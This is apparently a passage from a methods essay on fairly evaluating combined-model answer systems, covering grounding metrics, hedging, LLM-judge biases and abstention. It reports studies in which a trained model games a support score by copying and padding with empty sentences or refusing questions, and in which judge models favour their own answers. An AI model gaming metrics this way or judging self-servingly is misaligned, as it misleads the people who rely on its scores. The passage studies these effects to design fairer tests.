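Training can make this effect much larger. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to maximise the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the model copied much more of their text from the passages. The score on a separate check for the expected answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

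When Pham and colleagues added a penalty for copying, the model declined 64.5% of the questions and filled its answers with empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. They detected these sentences by checking whether the question alone supported them. The same test could find empty claims in a merged answer.

Some scores are high even when there is nothing to check an answer against. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that counted only contradictions of the supplied documents. Answers scored about 0.90 with documents and 0.98 without any, because answers without documents had nothing to contradict. Such a score would also have missed the rise in unverifiable claims in the clinical study by Jang and colleagues.

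### Vaguer claims and hedges

An answer can keep the same number of claims but make each one less specific. A grader will mark "The Forth Bridge opened in the late nineteenth century" as supported, just like "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890". Neither precision nor F1@K, which also rewards the number of supported claims, distinguishes the two.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making uncertain details vaguer and measures the share of information that remains. Suppose a reader knows only that a bridge opened in the nineteenth century, and every year is equally likely. Giving the exact year provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. Saying "late nineteenth century", if that means the last 25 years, provides log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is about 30% as much. The vaguer answer may be the best one possible if a model can't reliably give the year, but an evaluation should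 record the lost detail.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that such methods could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", and recommends reporting both an answer's precision and how much specificity it retains. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) compares methods by the number of facts they include at the same factual precision. This is the long-answer equivalent of comparing error rates at equal coverage.

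Hedging can change a score too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a weak sign of error.

By these figures, about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong, including about 11 that the models hedged. A grader who counted hedged answers as abstentions would find only about 33 wrong among the same answers. If a merging model hedges more often than the models it draws on, part of its apparent improvement may come from this grading rule. Graders should apply the same rule to both systems and report hedged answers separately.

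### What judge models reward besides facts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how layout affects a judge's preferences, using pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the plain one:

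| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. For the other column, Soumik expanded answers to almost three times their original length. Three judges tended to prefer the longer versions, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. The results show that such biases can be large, but these judges are now old, so the results don't establish how large the biases are in current models.

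In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. This doesn't prove that judges reward length itself, because a longer answer may also cover more of what a doctor needs.

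*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that a correlation between answer length and score can be misleading. Six configurations of two models answered 24 open exam questions and also graded the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875 out of 1. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded completeness, not length.

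Lin's graders had official answers or detailed marking criteria for most of the questions. Lin removed the criteria for 12 of these questions and found no measurable change. Removing the official answers as well raised scores by 7 points out of 100 and made the graders agree much less. A reference answer may therefore protect against some of the biases of a grader relying on its own impression.

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. To separate this bias from answer quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also rated them highly, so its bias was about one place, compared with almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

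Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this bias. The judges in the main test saw no names, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Dropping the scoring criteria also made little difference. The study shows that judges disagree in self-serving ways, but it can't show which judge was right because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A council is at risk of this bias whenever the judge also wrote part of the answer, as GPT-5.4 did in the spring council test.

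Rewriting the answers before they are judged may help, but only partly. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) studied cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the competitor's. But when the judge first paraphrased the competitor's answer into its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Without differences in style, the judges seem to have chosen the answer whose content matched their own, so a judge that makes the same factual error as the system can still approve that error however it is worded.

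The evidence on tone is more indirect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges scored answers lower for expressing uncertainty and higher for appealing to authority. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that "The answer is definitely X" may beat a more accurate answer that mentions an alternative. Hedging can therefore raise a system's score when graders treat it as an abstention, but lower it when a judge compares whole answers.

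### Designing a fair test

No single control deals with all these effects, so a fair test has to combine several:

| Control | What it rules out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | An advantage from answering fewer questions | A poor confidence measure for the single model |
| Equal numbers of claims | An advantage from writing less | Vaguer or emptier claims |
| Matched budget | An advantage from more computation | A poor use of that budget by the single model |
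| Best single model as the baseline | An advantage from simply including a better model | Luck in choosing that model |
| Counts of repairs and damage | Withheld errors that look like corrections | Lucky changes of answer |
| One format and blind grading | Rewards for layout or a known name | False beliefs shared with the judge |
| Human checks | Errors that judge models have in common | Errors that people also miss |

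Researchers should compare the combined system with the best single model, chosen on a separate set of questions and given the same amount of compute. The single model can use that compute to sample several answers to each question, give the most common one, and treat the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. It can then withhold its least confident answers until it answers the same share of questions as the combined system. Plotting error rates over a range of such shares is better still, because one system may be more accurate when both answer most questions and the other when both answer few.

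For long answers, both systems can write the same number of claims, or the single model can remove its least certain claims until the numbers match. Graders should also record how specific each claim is and discard any that could be inferred from the question alone. Otherwise a system could reach the required number with statements nobody would dispute.

Some answers will change from wrong to right by luck. On a question with four options, a system that replaces a wrong answer with one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. Running the single model twice shows how many answers ordinary variation changes from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong.

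The counts of repaired and damaged verdicts also show how strong the evidence is. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking study, the second-stage Tribunal repaired 16 verdicts and damaged 7, a net gain of nine. If repairs and damage were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance.

Before blind grading, a model that is neither being tested nor judging can rewrite all the answers in one plain format. Researchers then need to compare the claims before and after, because rewriting can add or remove mistakes. The judge should work from a reference answer or evidence wherever possible, so that its grades depend less on what it learned in training.

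A comparison between models can depend on the choice of judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a judge from the Claude Haiku family found almost the same rate of unsupported additions in answers by Haiku (0.25) and by a Llama model (0.26). A stronger judge found higher rates, 0.56 for Haiku and 0.41 for Llama. Self-preference may explain part of the change, but the Haiku judge also seems to have been lenient towards both models.

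Human checks should concentrate on the questions where the two systems' results differ, since these decide the comparison. Checking that a judge agrees with people on individual answers isn't enough, because a judge can grade those well and still be unable to rank systems that are nearly equal. The scores from the judge used by Levy and colleagues had correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 with two people's scores on 50 answers. But when two other models compared pairs of answers from 12 similar systems, they rated 79% of the pairs as ties, and their ranking of the systems had a correlation of −0.36 with the original judge's.

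### When abstaining more helps the user

A system whose only change is to withhold more answers may still be better for its users. In the opening example, the first combined system gives up 5 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention zero, this is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer is penalized by more than 5/20, or a quarter of a point. However, a single model with a good confidence measure might provide the same benefit with less computation.

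The same calculation gives different results for Şenol's two tests. On TruthfulQA, the method lost about 8.2 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 4.2 wrong ones. That lowers the net score and helps only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good. On 300 short questions from Natural Questions, five models lost about 3.2 right answers per 100 and avoided 13.8 wrong ones, so abstaining helped even if wrong answers are penalized much less. It worked better there partly because the models had been wrong on 41% of the questions, compared with 13% on TruthfulQA.

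Evaluations can also be unfair to a system that abstains for good reason. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested a system that abstained when the documents it had found didn't contain an answer. Scores based on relevance or word overlap with a reference penalised those abstentions. GPT-5.5 had the highest relevance score, 0.756, but scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness. Scoring informativeness separately, as TruthfulQA does, is fairer to such abstentions.

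An abstention also helps more when the reader can see it. Someone who reads "I don't know when the bridge opened" can look up the date or ask someone else. If a merged history leaves out a disputed date without saying so, the reader may assume that the models didn't disagree.
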